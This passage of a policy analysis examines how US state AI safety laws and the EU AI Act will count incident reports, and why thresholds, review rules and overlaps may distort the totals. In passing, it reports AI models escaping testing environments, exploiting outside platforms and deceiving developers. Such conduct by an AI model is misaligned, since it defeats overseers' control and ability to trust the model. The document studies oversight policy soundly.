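No authority appears to have published a count or summary of reports under any of these laws. California accepts reports from developers and the public through an online portal, but the Cal OES page that links to it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures. The state's first summary is due from 1 January 2027 and should cover the law's first year.

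That summary must cover incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the previous summary, regardless of when they happened or were reported. New York and Illinois have the same rule. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in each of the first two years, and the office reviews only eight in the first year. If it reviews the other four and all 12 new ones in the second year, the total would double from eight to 16 with no change in reports or harm.

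The review rule also gives officials some influence over the total. They must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public. If an office ignored public reports for two years and then hired staff to read them, the third summary could show a rise caused by the hiring rather than by more incidents.

The law also doesn't require the summary to give a number. The required "anonymized and aggregated information" could be a table by date and category or two paragraphs of description. Only the table would be of much use to anyone studying a trend.

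### Incidents outside the definition

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Many of these may not be reportable. An escape that injures nobody and falls short of the catastrophic threshold is reportable only if the model deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake.

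California's first summary could therefore show very few incidents for a year in which the governor spoke of dozens. A reader who saw only the summary might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

The definition of a reportable incident now looks likely to widen, which would cause another break in the record. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The next month, Newsom ordered new safety rules in response to alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November include expanding incident reporting. Suppose 40 escapes happen every year and three meet the present definition. If a new law covered all 40, the count would rise more than thirteenfold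 just after the state had given itself new powers over AI companies.

### Ten incidents and four blind spots

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined what reporting rules of this kind are likely to miss. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health, finance and aviation. They then tested whether the criteria would have flagged ten incidents, including cyberattacks, deepfakes and psychological harm, on the evidence available at different times. They also varied the details of each case to see when the result changed.

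Five of the ten cases led to full escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. Not all of the no-action results are failures, because the set included cases that tested the limits of the criteria. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, and less well for near misses and harm that builds up from many small incidents.

From these results and the wording of the laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead to under-detection:

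| Pattern | Effect on a count |
|---|---|
| A report is due only after confirmed harm, even for risks where waiting is dangerous | Warnings and near misses stay out of the record |
| Officials assess each incident alone | Thousands of small harms with one cause may never reach the threshold |
| Legal tests are hard to apply to the data a developer has | Companies may interpret the same rule differently |
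| The rules look for separate events | Continuous harm with no clear start or end produces no report |

For the first pattern, they cite international health rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. For the second, they cite an EU law on digital resilience in finance, which requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause.

The study's ten cases cannot represent every kind of AI harm, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. They assessed the cases against their own criteria rather than against each law, so their findings about the laws are based on reading the texts. The definition they quote from SB 53 comes from its whistleblower protections. It is wider than the definition for company reports because it includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage. The reporting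 duty is therefore somewhat narrower than they describe, which strengthens their argument.

For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies monitor a rate and report abnormal changes in it, as banks do with fraud losses. This would cover harms that the present laws miss, but it works only if the rate is measured the same way over time. Suppose a company normally flags 500 worrying conversations a month and must alert a regulator if the number rises by more than 20 percent. If it installs a more sensitive detector that flags 650, it must alert the regulator even though its users are no worse off. A less sensitive detector could hide a real increase. Gomez and colleagues want common definitions and continuous monitoring in place before anyone sets the thresholds, and they think reliable baselines will require pooling data from several developers.

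### Breaks to expect from 2027

The breaks below are predictions based on the wording of the laws, and none has happened yet. The most likely one would come from adding the states' report counts together. A widely used model will probably fall under all three laws, so one incident could produce three reports. Suppose 12 reportable incidents happen every year from 2026, and each state receives reports of all of them once its law applies and reviews those reports promptly.

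| Summary due at the start of | California | New York | Illinois | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| 2028 | 12 | 12 | – | 24 |
| 2029 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

The sum doubles twice and then falls by a quarter, while the real number of incidents stays at 12. Illinois adds to the distortion because its first summary may not appear until 2029 and would then cover two years. Even someone who followed Illinois alone would then see the reported count fall by half in 2030.

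Outsiders can't remove the duplicates, because the summaries are anonymous. They can only work out a range for the number of different incidents. If the states report 10, nine and eight incidents for the same period, the total is between 10, if the largest list includes everything on the other two, and 27, if none overlap. A shared reference number for each incident would solve the problem without revealing anything about the company.

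Different deadlines will also put some incidents in different years. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December, New York should receive a report by 23 December, but California may not receive one until 4 January. Under the faster deadline, a developer that reports on a reasonable belief may also find later that it was wrong. The laws allow companies to amend a report but don't require it, so New York's and Illinois's counts could include some incidents that further investigation would have ruled out.

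In Europe, one incident could be counted twice within a single legal system. If a systemic-risk model causes harm as part of a high-risk product, the model's provider might report to the EU AI Office and the product's provider to a national authority. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to consolidate these reports.

California alone could produce two overlapping totals. Starting in 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish a separate yearly summary of reports from employees who warn of catastrophic risks or violations of the law. An employee and a company may both report the same event, and the two summaries use different definitions.

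A company that crosses the revenue threshold could cause a smaller step in the number of reports. It already had a duty to report incidents, but now it can be fined for failing to do so. A developer with four reportable incidents a year might report only one while it faces no penalty, and all four once it does. The step would probably come in January, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue also counts, so a developer could cross the threshold at any time if a larger company bought it. The effect of fines is uncertain. Some small developers will report everything anyway, and Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines can also deter reports.

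The computing threshold may change the count more gradually. If it stays at 10²⁶ operations, it will cover more developers every year as training runs get larger. More efficient training could have the opposite effect if developers can build dangerous models below the threshold. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on all three. A higher threshold would keep the law focused on the most advanced models, but some companies would drop out of the record.

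A federal reporting rule could have a similar effect. All three states may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state one. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California and Illinois could accept a rule that sends them no reports. If most developers switched, counts in those two states could fall almost to zero while New York's stayed level.

### What a year of zero would mean

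With thresholds this high, some states may report no incidents. A zero could mean that nothing happened, that a developer failed to notice an incident, that its lawyers decided the incident did not qualify, or that the developer illegally failed to report it.

Even with perfect reporting, a single quiet year says little about a rare event. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of *λ* a year and developers report a share *p* of them, the chance of a year with no reports is

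*P*(0) = e^(−*λp*)

If an average of *λ* incidents occur each year and developers report a fraction *p* of them, the chance of a year with no reports falls to 5 percent when *λp* is about 3. A year with no reports is therefore compatible with an average of up to three incidents a year if developers report all of them, six if they report half, and 30 if they report one in ten. The first few summaries might look the same whether the law greatly improves safety or barely affects it.

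The deception category will probably supply most of the reports, because the other three require injuries or enormous damage. Its count also depends most on how carefully companies monitor their models. A developer that reads its models' internal reasoning closely will catch more deception than one that doesn't, and each developer judges for itself whether an episode shows a "materially increased" risk. If the leading companies improve their monitoring in 2027, the number of deception reports could rise even if their models become more honest.

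### How the laws compare with better designs

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event date in each report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified in Articles 55 and 73 |
| Nil reports | No | No | No | No |
| Stable definitions | Yearly review of which models and companies count, and wider reporting proposed | Yearly recommendations for changes | Yearly recommendations for changes | Broad terms that authorities still have to interpret |
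| Exposure data | No | No | No | Companies must monitor their products, but with no common method |
| Public release | Anonymised summary | Anonymised summary and a list of large developers | Anonymised summary and audit findings | None required |

The state laws are strongest on event dates, which they require for every incident. But the public benefits only if officials use those dates in their summaries, and no law requires them to. An agency could fix this without new legislation by adding a table of incidents by the year they occurred.

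None of the laws requires a company to state that it had no incidents to report. Large developers in all three states must submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If a developer stops submitting them, officials have a reason to contact it. But a company can submit them on time without having a working system for detecting incidents.

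Illinois's audits could partly fill that gap. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. The audit covers the company's safety framework, not the reporting section of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company filed every required report. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents, and the auditor must assess whether the company substantially complied with the framework. If the auditor found that a company had not followed its own detection procedures, readers would have reason to doubt a count of zero incidents from that company.

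New York has the most room to improve its record. It will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, so outsiders will know when a new developer is added. Its office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation if it decides they would help safety and transparency. These could plausibly include nil reports and basic figures on use, such as the number of users or conversations. California and Illinois would probably need to amend their laws to do the same.

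### Secrecy and high thresholds

All three states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by finding that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The argument is strong for a report that describes how someone stole a model or how a model got past its controls, since others could copy the method before the developer fixes the weakness. A company may also write more candidly if its competitors and opponents in court won't read the report.

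The argument for secrecy is much weaker for dates and categories. Nobody can attack a model just by knowing that one loss-of-control incident happened in the third quarter. But so few companies train frontier models that readers might guess which one was involved. Officials could reduce this risk by giving only the year of each incident or by publishing the figures after a delay. Keeping the counts secret also protects the agency, because nobody outside can tell whether the total fell because models became safer or because reports went unread.

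High reporting thresholds have advantages that their critics sometimes understate. A regulator with few staff can properly investigate a handful of grave incidents, and a narrow definition based on deaths and injuries is close to the fixed core of severe incidents that helps keep a series comparable over time. The legislature also wrote in SB 53's findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it expected to revisit the question because those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

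But a core needs a wider set of reports around it, and the state laws don't require one. In California and Illinois, developers may voluntarily report incidents involving less powerful models, though they gain little by doing so. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but falls far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Such cases are more common than catastrophes and could show a trend much sooner.

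*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Adding a second tier of reports for less serious incidents would serve that purpose better than lowering the existing threshold. The state could count the two tiers separately, so that totals for the most serious incidents remained comparable before and after the wider reporting began.
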